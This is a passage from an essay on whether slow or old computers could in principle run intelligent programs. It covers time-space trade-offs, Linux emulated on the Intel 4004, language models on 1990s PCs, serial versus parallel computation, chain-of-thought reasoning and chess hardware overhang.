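This produces a tree of calculations with up to *t*/*b* levels. The obvious way to work through the tree stores about *b* cells of results at every level, or *t* cells in total, which saves no space. But in 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that reuses the same *b* cells of working space at every level and stores only a number about log *b* bits long for each. The total is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) × log *b*. This is smallest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*), because smaller blocks make the tree taller and larger ones need more working space.

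The program can't determine in advance which earlier block last visited a segment, because that depends on the computation it is redoing. Williams deals with this by trying every possible pattern of head movements and rejecting any that prove inconsistent.

Saving memory this way takes vastly more time. Cook and Mertz's method of sharing the working space needs a calculation at each block that takes time exponential in *b*. For a computation of only a million steps, which the reference PC could do in three thousandths of a second, *b* is about 4,500, and 2^4,500 has more than 1,300 digits. Williams asks whether a less extreme trade of time for memory is possible, but leaves the question open.

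Other limits keep the result from helping the owner of a small computer. An ordinary computer can go straight to any position in its memory, so *b* steps can touch *b* scattered positions, and Williams doesn't know how to extend the proof to such machines in general. The proof does extend to programs whose pattern of memory use can be worked out in advance. Running a standard language model is close to this, because it does the same multiplications in the same order whatever the text. But the theorem leaves the input out of the memory count and lets the machine reread it any number of times. A model's parameters are input in this sense, so a billion of them would still have to be stored on disk.

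Nye (2025) claims in the preprint *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* to have removed the logarithm, leaving √*t*. If the proof is right, a trillion steps would need about a million places instead of six million. That would be mathematically interesting, but it wouldn't help somebody who can't wait for 2^*b* steps.

Still, the theorem slightly strengthens the equivalence argument in principle. Time can replace far more memory than people used to think.

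### Linux on a calculator chip

A missing instruction is easier to replace than missing memory, because the substitute is a short program rather than more hardware, such as a routine that multiplies by repeated addition. In *Slowly booting full Linux on the intel 4004*, published in September 2024, the programmer Dmitry Grinberg describes a far more extreme example. He got the Linux operating system to run on the Intel 4004, a 1971 processor that Intel developed for a calculator.

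The 4004 works on four bits at a time. It can add and subtract, but it has no instructions for the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. AND gives 1 if both of two bits are 1, OR gives 1 if at least one of them is, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. A program can still compute all three by adding. The sum of two bits in binary is 00, 01 or 10. The left digit is 1 only when both bits are 1, so it is their AND, and the right digit is their XOR. If the program adds an extra 1, the sum is 01, 10 or 11, and the left digit is their OR.

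Separating the bits, adding them and putting the answers back together takes dozens of instructions for every four bits, and Linux needs a processor that handles 32 bits at once. The 4004 can also nest subroutine calls only three deep and address only 4,096 bytes of program. Linux therefore can't run on it directly, so Grinberg wrote an emulator of the MIPS R3000, a 32-bit processor, in the 4004's instructions.

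The 4004 on Grinberg's board carries out about 90,000 instructions per second, and the processor it emulates carries out about 75, so each emulated instruction takes about 1,200 real ones. Dividing two 32-bit numbers can take almost a second. Grinberg says Linux takes 4.76 days to start. A command that lists the files in a directory took 16 hours to show its result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU*.

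Grinberg reached 4.76 days by improving the software. When his emulator first handled realistic memory and storage, he calculated that starting Linux would take 8.9 days. He then replaced the routines for logic and multiplication with tables of ready-made answers, which made multiplication eight times faster, and removed parts of Linux the machine would never use. These and many smaller changes nearly halved the time on the same processor.

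The 4004 is the only general-purpose processor on the board, but it relies heavily on modern storage. Its own 1970s memory chips hold 440 bytes. Linux runs from two modern memory chips with up to 16 megabytes, which the 4004 reads one bit at a time through its output and input pins, and the files are on a memory card. Fetching an instruction from the modern chips takes longer, on average, than carrying it out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an old processor can stand in for a newer one, but only with more memory than it originally had.

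### Addresses, fractions, dice and keyboards

The 4004's 12-bit addresses can distinguish only 4,096 positions, so it can't address a longer program. Grinberg's emulator exceeded this limit, so he fitted twice as much program memory and used an output pin to choose which half the processor reads. Jumping from one half to the other takes a few extra instructions. Similarly, a Pentium II can directly address about 4.3 billion bytes with 32 bits, but it could go through a much larger file by loading one piece at a time.

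Like many old processors, the machine that Grinberg emulates has no circuits for floating-point numbers, so Linux has to imitate floating-point arithmetic with whole-number instructions. Grinberg measured the slowdown with a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, in 13 rows of 40 characters. The floating-point version takes about 30 days, while a version he wrote with whole numbers takes less than nine hours, which is at least 80 times faster. An old machine without floating-point circuits could still run a neural network, but its programmer would have a strong reason to rewrite the network with whole numbers.

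Language models usually choose each token partly at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance. Turing considered computers with an instruction such as "throw the die", and remarked that an observer can't normally tell such a machine from one that takes its choices from the digits of π. Most programs similarly use a formula that produces random-looking numbers. An old computer can use the same formula, and if it starts from the same number, it makes the same choices. True randomness matters when someone could benefit from guessing the numbers, as with a password. In that case, the owner of the old computer can throw dice and type in the results.

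A slow machine may also miss input that arrives too quickly. Grinberg rejected one communications chip because the 4004 itself would have had to signal the sender to pause, and it couldn't have done so in time. He used a chip that stores up to 64 bytes and pauses the sender automatically. He also slowed the emulator's clock, which advances with the number of emulated instructions. A second on that clock takes almost four hours, so a program that checks the time gets normal readings. This works as long as whatever the machine interacts with waits for it, as a person at a keyboard may be willing to do.

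Computer parts can have deadlines too. The modern memory chips need regular pauses to refresh their contents, and the manufacturer allows a program to keep them busy for at most eight microseconds at a time. Grinberg misread this as eight milliseconds and exceeded the limit almost a thousandfold, but luckily the chips still worked. One of the 1970s chips occasionally lost a bit, which turned some letters "i" into "h", and Grinberg had to search through millions of processor cycles to find the cause. "Enough time" for an emulation may be centuries, during which somebody has to keep replacing parts and checking for errors.

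### Language models on old PCs

The tests by EXO Labs on the reference PC give a better idea of what these limits mean for AI. An answer of 500 tokens is about a page of text. At the speeds EXO Labs reported, the PC would need the following times to write one:

| Parameters | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 13 seconds |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 8 minutes |
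| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | 15 hours |

For the last row, EXO Labs timed a piece of the model that fitted in memory and added the time it would take to read the rest from disk. The estimate looks optimistic. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up four billion bytes, and the PC would have to read all of them for every token. Reading them in the 108 seconds that EXO Labs allows would require a disk speed of at least 37 million bytes per second, which is faster than disks of the time. EXO Labs may have assumed fewer bytes per parameter. With four bytes per parameter and a more typical disk speed of 10 million bytes per second, each token would take about eight minutes, and the page almost three days.

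EXO Labs also suspected an instruction-set problem when its first attempt to compile the program with a newer compiler failed. It thought the cause might be the conditional move, an instruction that older processors lack. This was probably not the cause, because the instruction was introduced with the Pentium Pro and the Pentium II has it too. Switching to an older compiler solved the problem.

In 2025 the programmer Yeo Kheng Meng adapted the same program to run on DOS, the operating system that PCs used before Windows, and tested it on machines from the 1990s to 2024. A 66 MHz 486 with 32 megabytes of memory produced 2.08 tokens per second with the smallest model and couldn't run any of the others.

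To see whether memory was the reason, we can compare each machine's memory with the size of the first model that failed. The program stores each parameter as a 32-bit (four-byte) number, and Yeo's version loads all of them before it starts.

| Machine | Memory | Largest model that ran | Parameters of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 32 MB | 260,000 | 60 MB |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 96 MB | 15 million | 168 MB |
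| Pentium III, 667 MHz | 512 MB | 42 million | 440 MB |
| Ryzen 5, 3.8 GHz | 128 GB | 15 million | 168 MB |

Too little memory explains why the 486 and the Pentium MMX failed. It may also explain why the Pentium III failed, since its memory could hold the parameters but the program also needs room for intermediate results. It can't explain why a 2024 desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory failed on a 168-megabyte model. The program reported that it couldn't obtain the memory, and Yeo suspects a bug in the software that gives DOS programs access to large amounts of memory, or in how the computer supports it.

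The 486 lacked the memory to run the 15-million-parameter model with Yeo's program, but it could have produced the same text with a program that read the model from disk piece by piece. Yeo considered loading the file only as the program needed it, but decided that this would just postpone the work, because the model uses nearly all its parameters anyway. That is true on a machine with enough memory to keep them, but on the 486 the program could discard each piece after using it. On the Pentium MMX, the 15-million-parameter model ran 36 times slower than the smallest one, and at the same ratio the 486 would need about 17 seconds of arithmetic per token. If its disk delivered a million bytes per second, reading the model's 60 megabytes would add a minute per token, and a page would take almost eleven hours.

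Yeo's results also show that a program may not run much faster on a new processor if it doesn't use the processor's newer features. With the 15-million-parameter model, the 2024 desktop was only 1.4 times as fast as a laptop from 2004, though the desktop's clock runs more than twice as fast. Yeo had compiled the program for the instruction set of the Intel 386, from 1985, and DOS uses only one of the desktop's six cores. Newer instructions can process many numbers at once, but somebody has to write or compile the program to use them.

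### Could a Commodore 64 be fluent?

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* uses memory to argue that some computers are too small to be dangerous. Its main example is the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 KiB of memory and, by the essay's estimate, a speed of 25,000 FLOP/s. A typical person knows about 20,000 words, and the essay argues that these would not fit in the machine's memory without compression, let alone with their definitions. It cites a list of 10,000 common words that takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the machine's 65,536.

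Compression weakens the first part of the argument. A program can store an alphabetical list by recording how many letters each word shares with the one before, so "computers" after "computer" takes only an 8 and an "s". The Commodore 64 has 26 bits for each of 20,000 words, which may well be enough to list them. But using a language also requires storing what its words mean. Programs that represent a word's meaning with numbers generally use at least 100 per word. At one byte per number, the Commodore 64 could hold 655 words and nothing else. SHRDLU, an early program that could talk only about toy blocks, needed between 450 and 630 kilobytes for fewer than 500 words.

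A language model doesn't store words separately like this, so counting words doesn't settle the matter. A model with 260,000 parameters, each limited to three possible values, would take up about 52 kilobytes and leave 14 for the program and its working data. It might write very simple stories. I still think the essay is right that a sealed Commodore 64 couldn't use language as freely as a person does, though it doesn't prove this. A proof would have to cover every program of up to 524,288 bits.

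The essay's second example is a simulation of molecules in a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 positions. Each position has nine four-byte numbers, and the program stores both an old and a new state, so it needs 72,000 bytes, slightly more than the machine has. If only neighbouring positions affect each other, the program could fit in memory by keeping a copy of one or two layers instead of the whole old state, but a slightly bigger cube would still not fit.

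The essay concedes that external storage changes the situation, because a disk drive under the computer's control is effectively more memory, only slower. Grinberg mentions that somebody had already run Linux by emulation on the 6510, the Commodore 64's processor, in 2023. Even Grinberg's reduced version of Linux takes up about 2.5 megabytes, so that project must have relied on extra storage too.

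The essay makes an exception for cassettes because a person has to press "play" or "record". This seems mistaken, since the program can display which tape to insert and which button to press, and a patient person who follows the instructions can do the work of a motor. The essay also regards write-once discs as safer than rewritable ones. But write-once discs are not much of an obstacle for a language model, because its parameters never change while it is running and only its working data need rewritable storage.

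Small machines can also pool their memory. Turing noted that the storage capacities of two connected machines add up. Holding a billion four-byte parameters would take about 61,000 Commodore 64s, or one with a large modern disk. About 23,000 of the machine's own floppy disks would also work, but someone would have to insert every disk for each token.

With the modern disk, the processor would need about 22 hours of arithmetic per token at 25,000 FLOP/s. A one-page answer would take about fifteen months, plus the time spent reading the disk.

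## Whether the time a computation takes matters to intelligence

The owner of an old computer can add disks and write routines to replace missing instructions, but the computer will still be slow. According to the second step of the equivalence argument, a machine's intelligence depends on what it computes and not on how fast, so the slowness doesn't matter.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The reference Pentium II would need about 1.8 billion years to do this much computation at its maximum speed. At the speed it reached with the small story model, it would need about 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. With enough disk storage, the machine could do the training in principle, but the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable before it finishes.

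Even a much shorter wait can make a weather forecast useless. If one computer takes an hour to forecast tomorrow's weather, a machine 168 times slower takes a week and produces the same forecast six days too late. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern quotes a similar example from the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan. Lipton and Regan conclude that when an exact answer takes too long, people should change the problem, for instance by accepting an approximate answer.

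A weather forecast that arrives after the weather still has some value, because a meteorologist can compare it with what happened to test the equations. Other answers, such as mathematical proofs, lose nothing by being late, so a slow machine is at less of a disadvantage in mathematics than in crossing a road.

### Having a program and knowing the answer

In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Nobody would say that they knew the next prime after it, even though a short program could find it by testing one number after another, and mathematicians can say in advance how many steps would be enough. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) suggests that people know the first prime but not the second because they have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first, but no comparably fast method that is guaranteed to find the second.

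He makes a similar suggestion about knowledge in general. Knowing Spanish means having some internal method for answering a large range of questions, and he would add "in a reasonable amount of time". Someone who needs a week with a dictionary to return a greeting doesn't know Spanish, even if the reply is perfect.

Gwern argues that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than the ant. The same objection applies to Deutsch's view that people could understand anything an AI could.

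These examples are good evidence that the ordinary meaning of "know" includes a vague time limit. "Intelligent" probably works the same way. A defender of step 2 can answer that this is only a fact about words, and that the interesting question is what a machine can do in principle. The defender then needs to say what two machines must have in common to count as computing the same thing, which is difficult.

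### The table that answers everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses without reasoning. Its makers have already written a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation up to some length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply. It would pass the Turing test, but Block denied that it was intelligent.

Nobody could build it, because even if the interrogator types only 200 characters, each a letter or a space, there are 27^200 possible texts, or about 10^286. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

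Aaronson uses the table to show what critics of AI would have to prove. He sets 10^20 bits as a generous limit on what two people would exchange before one was convinced that the other was conscious. The table for such a conversation is finite, so in principle a computer could use it. Anyone who says that a computer could never pass the test must therefore show that every suitable program would need an impossible amount of time, memory or code. Critics could conjecture this, but Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for it and no prospect of a proof. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a different conjecture to him, that an efficient program exists but nobody could ever find it.

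Language models have since made both conjectures less plausible. People have found programs that hold long conversations and whose parameters fit on ordinary disks. Finding them took roughly 10^25 operations instead of 10^286. This doesn't show that such a program could pass every stricter or longer test.

The table also matters to the dispute over Searle's Chinese room. Several of his critics say he encourages us to imagine something as simple as the table, which they agree would not understand anything. A compact program with the same behaviour would be different, because we could explain its compactness only by supposing that it represents concepts, learns and reasons. On this view, efficiency separates a mind from the table. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats the table more dismissively,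 as a demonstration that enough memory can reduce computing to almost nothing, much as a person who has memorised a value doesn't have to calculate it.

If "what a machine computes" means only which reply it gives to which message, then the table computes the same thing as a person, and by step 2 it is just as intelligent. People who agree with Block have to reject this form of step 2, but they can keep a stricter version, in which two machines compute the same thing only if they go through corresponding steps. The equivalence argument also works with the stricter version, because a Pentium II emulating a modern computer goes through a counterpart of every step of the machine it imitates, while the table doesn't go through counterparts of the person's steps.

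Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, also gives no reason to rule out a mind on the old PC. Complexity theorists generally call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time, and inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem, *n*. The school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers is efficient because it takes about *n*^2 steps. Splitting an *n*-digit number into its prime factors takes about 2^(*n*^(1/3)) steps by the fastest method known for an ordinary computer, so that method is not efficient. Running either method on a machine a million times slower multiplies every running time by a million but doesn't change whether the method is efficient. So if efficiency in this sense made a program a mind, the same program would be a mind on the Pentium II.

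### Speeding up a mind or its surroundings

The best case against counting time as part of intelligence starts from the question of what a mind's speed is measured against. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines an agent interacting with an environment and considers what happens when either or both run faster.

| What runs faster | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | None, unless there is an outside clock |
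| Only the agent | Better reasoned, but with less new information for each moment of thought |
| Only the environment | Better informed, but with less time to reason |

Suppose a Pentium II simulates a whole town and its inhabitants. Each second in the town takes the PC many years to compute, but the inhabitants could not tell, because everything around them is equally slow. It is hard to believe that moving the simulation to a faster computer would make them more intelligent.

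In the other two cases, relative speed does affect decisions. Hutter compares the third to having colleagues who answer your questions very slowly. If they speed up, you learn more before each decision, which feels the same as if you had slowed down. He expects both kinds of improvement to run out, because an agent with limited computing power can use only so much information, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a few observations.

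Speed can also change the answer. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are interrupted and improve it if they have more time. For example, a chess program with three minutes per move may look further ahead until the time is up. On a faster computer, it may find a trap that it would have missed on the Pentium II and choose a different move. When there is a deadline, what the program computes depends on how fast it computes, so the separation of the two in step 2 no longer holds.

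Extra speed helps only if the program can use it and there is room to improve. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't play better on a faster machine. Hutter adds that in more realistic situations many learning programs stop improving before they reach the best possible behaviour. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

Hutter favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, whether computation time matters depends on which environments we include. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes turns with its environment, which always waits for it to act, so a slower agent that made the same decisions would get the same score. If we include environments that don't wait, such as those with predators or falling objects, the Pentium II will score worse than a modern computer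 running the same program.

### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU at about 10^15 FLOP/s, almost three million times the reference PC's maximum. How much more a faster machine can do in the same time depends on how the cost of a problem grows with its size. Suppose the old machine can just manage a problem of size 50, and the new one is a million times faster:

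| Steps needed for size *n* | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 50 | 50,000,000 |
| *n*^3 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2^*n* | 50 | 70 |

If a problem of size *n* takes *n*^3 steps, a machine a million times as fast can handle problems 100 times as large in the same time, because 100^3 is a million. If the problem takes 2^*n* steps, the faster machine can handle problems only about 20 units larger, because 2^20 is about a million. The time needed for Pinker's search through every possible theory grows exponentially, as in the second case.

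On such problems a better idea can help far more than speed. Nobody can put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each, and a person sees why at once. As Aaronson describes, standard solving programs given this problem as a logical formula try one arrangement after another and need exponentially many steps. Running them a million times faster therefore hardly helps.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues that machines won't improve themselves explosively, because more intelligent minds are harder to design. If the difficulty grows as the square of the mind's intelligence, he says, then an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design only a mind 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100 per cent. Gwern also reconstructs a more general version of the argument, in which most tasks that need intelligence are so hard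 that a better machine solves only slightly larger problems, gets slightly better results, and makes little difference to the world.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes almost every step of this, starting with the claim that the tasks are so hard. Theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a list of cities. But people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which for most purposes is as good as the exact answer.

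Gwern also argues that slightly better results can have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and small advantages add up over many decisions. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human player ever. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If we treat this as its chance of winning, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

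The first reply is stronger, but if it is right, much of the gain comes from programs. People have to invent the approximate methods, and the Pentium II can run them too. But these methods also make fast hardware more valuable. If an approximation reduces the number of steps from 2^*n* to *n*^3, a million-fold speed-up multiplies the size of the largest problem a computer can solve in a given time by 100, instead of adding 20 to it. The second reply applies best to contests. A company that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals may take most of their profits, while a slight improvement in a weather forecast brings only a slight benefit.

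### More processors rather than faster ones

Most of the H100's advantage over the Pentium II comes from doing many operations at once. Clock speeds have grown much less. The 2024 desktop that Yeo tested runs at 3.8 GHz, eleven times the clock speed of the reference PC, although new processors also do more in each clock cycle.

Much of the work of training a language model can be done in parallel. If the work divided perfectly, about seven billion Pentium IIs, almost one for every person alive, could finish GPT-4's training in three months. But each adjustment to the model's parameters starts from the result of the last, so although many processors can work out an adjustment together, the adjustments have to happen in order. Epoch AI acknowledges that "effective compute", its measure of computation adjusted for better algorithms, ignores the difference between serial and parallel work.

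Many processors can't always replace one fast processor, although one processor can imitate many by simulating each in turn, as brain simulations do. Suppose a job consists of 10^12 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. At one step per tick, the Pentium II takes 48 minutes and the 3.8 GHz desktop takes a little over four. Adding ten thousand more desktops would not finish the job any sooner. On a job like this, modern hardware is nowhere near three million times faster.

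### Problems that more processors can't shorten

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems for AI are partly of this kind, including mathematical reasoning, planning and predicting how physical systems move. They say that progress on these problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. They compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. Both may take the same total work, but several people can fill in the easy puzzles at the same time, whereas each number in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

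To make this precise, Liu and colleagues consider problems with a yes-or-no answer and imagine a circuit that solves them. The circuit consists of simple components called gates, arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer work at once, but each layer has to wait for the one before. A problem of size *n* counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with two limits on its growth:

- The number of gates in a layer grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.
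- The number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*.

When *n* is a million, log *n* is about 20, so a circuit with (log *n*)^2 layers has only about 400. The class of parallel problems is called TC, after "threshold circuits", because some of the gates check whether most of their inputs are 1. Problems outside this class are inherently serial.

Dividing a long computation among many processors can reduce the number of steps that must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but 512 processors can add them in pairs, leaving 512 numbers after the first round, 256 after the second, and one after the tenth.

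Rule 110, a procedure that generates each row of 0s and 1s from the row above, seems to have no such shortcut. Each new cell depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is 0 if those three cells are 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise 1. Starting from 00001, with 0s on either side, the next rows are 00011, 00111 and 01101. A million processors could fill in a row of a million cells at once, but to find a cell in the millionth row they apparently have to go through all the rows before it.

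Nobody has proved that even one of the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time is inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some are, as most complexity theorists believe. The main evidence comes from problems such as working out the output of a given circuit. If shallow circuits could solve this problem, they could solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and nobody has found a way to do that in decades of research.

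Applying these results to AI requires the further hypothesis that AI tasks are also inherently serial. Liu and colleagues prove that even choosing an approximately best action is inherently serial in certain decision problems they constructed for the proof. They don't prove this for the decisions a robot or a company faces. For mathematics questions, they note that a solution often consists of a network of calculations that depend on one another, like a circuit. This dependence is plausibly an obstacle in long problems, but not much of one in a five-step school exercise.

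They also mention two limits to their claims, which are about the hardest cases. A parallel method might still solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or find an approximate answer that is good enough. Gwern suggests the same two ways around problems that need exponential computing resources.

### How writing out steps adds serial computation

A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, say 50. If it has to answer immediately, those layers limit the longest chain of dependent steps it can perform, however many GPUs run it and however long the question is. Theorists have shown that such a model, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC^0, the part of TC for which a constant number of layers is enough.

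In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe how this affects a model that has to keep track of a changing situation. Each time the model combines its record of the situation with new information, the updated record appears in a later layer, so after enough updates the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100, then tried to guess it. The model answered "lower" to 60 and 41 but "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers.

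Some long sequences of updates can be computed in fewer steps. Mozer and colleagues report that log *n* layers are enough to determine which of *n* points in a network are connected, although training may not find this solution.

A model can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Suppose a question lists some roads between numbered towns and asks whether town 4 connects to town 7 or town 5. The relevant roads are 4–9, 9–2 and 2–7, mixed in with others. The model can proceed as follows:

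1. It looks for a road from 4 and writes "9".
2. The 9 becomes part of the input, so the model can start again from its first layer, look for a road from 9, and write "2".
3. In the same way, it finds the road from 2 and writes "7".
4. It answers "town 7".

Each token a transformer writes sends the result of the last layer back to the first. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 50,000 layers of computation in sequence. Its parameters stay the same, so the extra ability comes from running it for longer. In theory, a transformer that can write enough steps can carry out any method that takes polynomial time.

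Mozer and colleagues consider this remedy inefficient. People work out which meaning of "bank" a speaker intends without talking themselves through it, and a model shouldn't have to either. They recommend recurrent designs, which pass results from one token to the next inside the network, though these are harder to train in parallel.

### One long chain or many short ones

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can have a model write one long chain of thought, or write many short ones at the same time and take a majority vote. The second method suits parallel hardware better. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem on which this method works very badly.

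The problem resembles the one about towns. A map consists of two separate networks, and the model has to determine which of two destinations is connected to a starting point. The first result is that a transformer can solve this problem with one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the map's size, but a majority vote over chains of constant length does little better than chance on large maps, even if the number of chains also grows as a fixed power of the map's size. The proof assumes that circuits with a constant number of layers can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little working memory. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

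This result shows that the number of short chains must grow faster than any power of the size of the map, but not that it must grow exponentially. To show an exponential gap, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simplified searcher that can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. They first considered a map of two separate paths. If the searcher looks up fewer than roughly half the points on a path, it has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being right, so a vote among a thousand such searchers does no better than chance.

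Mirtaheri and colleagues then considered maps with a series of junctions, where one of the two ways to the next junction is twice as long as the other and nothing shows which is shorter. A searcher that guesses each time will, on average, take a route one and a half times as long as the shortest. If it can make somewhat more than twice as many queries as the shortest route needs, it almost always succeeds when there are many junctions. If it can make somewhat fewer than one and a half times as many queries as the shortest route needs, it has to be unusually lucky to succeed, and the number of searchers needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. They admit that they haven't proved that real transformers are as limited as the searcher.

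Their experiments suggest that the simplification is reasonable. They trained small four-layer transformers on maps with dead ends and up to five stages. A model that had learned to write out a full exploration, including wrong turns, always found a valid route, while one that had seen only shortest routes never found one on the largest maps. A searcher choosing at random would take the shortest route on such a map once in 768 tries on average, so it would need about 530 independent tries for an even chance of finding it. On smaller maps, the success of many short chains closely matched this kind of calculation.

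Three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters behaved similarly. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Below that length, extra votes barely helped.

This road problem is not inherently serial as Liu and colleagues define it, because log *n* layers are enough to solve it. Models with a fixed number of layers fail on maps that are too large for them, but a deeper model could handle larger maps without writing anything down. Liu and colleagues do cite evidence from ordinary mathematics tests, where longer chains beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens.

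Adding serial steps also has diminishing returns. In the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, once the chains were long enough to solve the problem fairly often, improving results by running more chains took less computation than making them longer.

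## How much of measured AI progress came from hardware

Researchers can separate hardware's contribution to AI progress from software's by changing the computer and the program one at a time. Running old and new programs on the same computer shows the gain from software, while running the same program on old and new computers shows the gain from hardware. Researchers have tried this with chess and logic problems. They can't do it with today's largest language models, because a computer from the 1990s would need over a billion years to train one. Instead, they compare small models and look for patterns in published results.

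### A modern chess program at the speed of a 1994 PC

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how much computing a better program, Stockfish 8, would have needed. Stockfish 8 was one of the strongest programs that search through possible moves without a neural network.

A slower computer has time to examine fewer positions before it must move, so Hippke could simulate old computers on a new one:

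1. Limit the number of positions that Stockfish may examine during a game.
2. Have it play about 10,000 games against versions of itself with other limits and against older programs.
3. Calculate each version's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, from the results.
4. Use old speed tests to estimate how many MIPS a computer would need to examine that many positions in a tournament game.

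Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary PC could have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if the program had existed. Moravec thought Deep Blue's chess processing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS on an ordinary computer, 44,000 times what Stockfish needed.

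Chess in the 1990s therefore had a hardware overhang, meaning that existing hardware could have done much more if people had known better programs. Hippke estimates that the overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It was smaller for the 386 PCs of the 1980s, which were too slow to do much with any program.

The experiment has two weak points. Hippke simulated the speed of the old machines instead of using them. He estimates that the computing figures could be wrong by about 20 per cent, and certainly by less than 50. He also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory throughout, far more than a home computer had in 1994. Chess programs use memory to store positions they have already analysed, so a real 486 would probably have played somewhat worse.

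In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced the MIPS estimates with speeds measured by running Stockfish 8 on old computers. This moved the date at which a PC could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs available at the time didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the overhang was still about ten years.

The figures in the follow-up could even support a date before 1997. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds Hippke's calculation allows per move. With that many positions, Stockfish was rated almost 3,000. But Hippke warns that the match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few for computers that old.

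Programs with neural networks do less well on slow machines. Hippke estimates that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, which would still have been enough to beat Kasparov. Hippke also estimates that Stockfish could play as well with about half the computing power.

These results support part of the equivalence argument, since for chess the old hardware was good enough and only the program was missing. They don't show that people could have found the program without better hardware. Stockfish's developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, often with 30 seconds for the whole game. A four-core PC from 2020 examines about 7.8 million positions per second, over 1,200 times as many as the 1995 Pentium. The Pentium would need more than ten hours to play a game as well as the PC does in 30 seconds, and more than a year to play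 a thousand of them. Developers in 1995 could have tested with shallower searches, but a change that helps a shallow search may not help a deep one.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring both how little computing a new program needs to match an old one and how much an old program needs to match a new one. In his made-up example, the new program beats the old one with 1 per cent of the old hardware, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. The same software improvement would then be worth a factor of 100 on old computers and 10,000 on new ones. This can happen because programmers write for the computers they have, and a method that is sensible on a small computer may waste most of the power of a large one.

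Ratings for old chess programs on new computers were hard to find. When Hippke wrote *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a large rating list included Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, but only on an old Pentium.

### Whether a chess rating is the right scale

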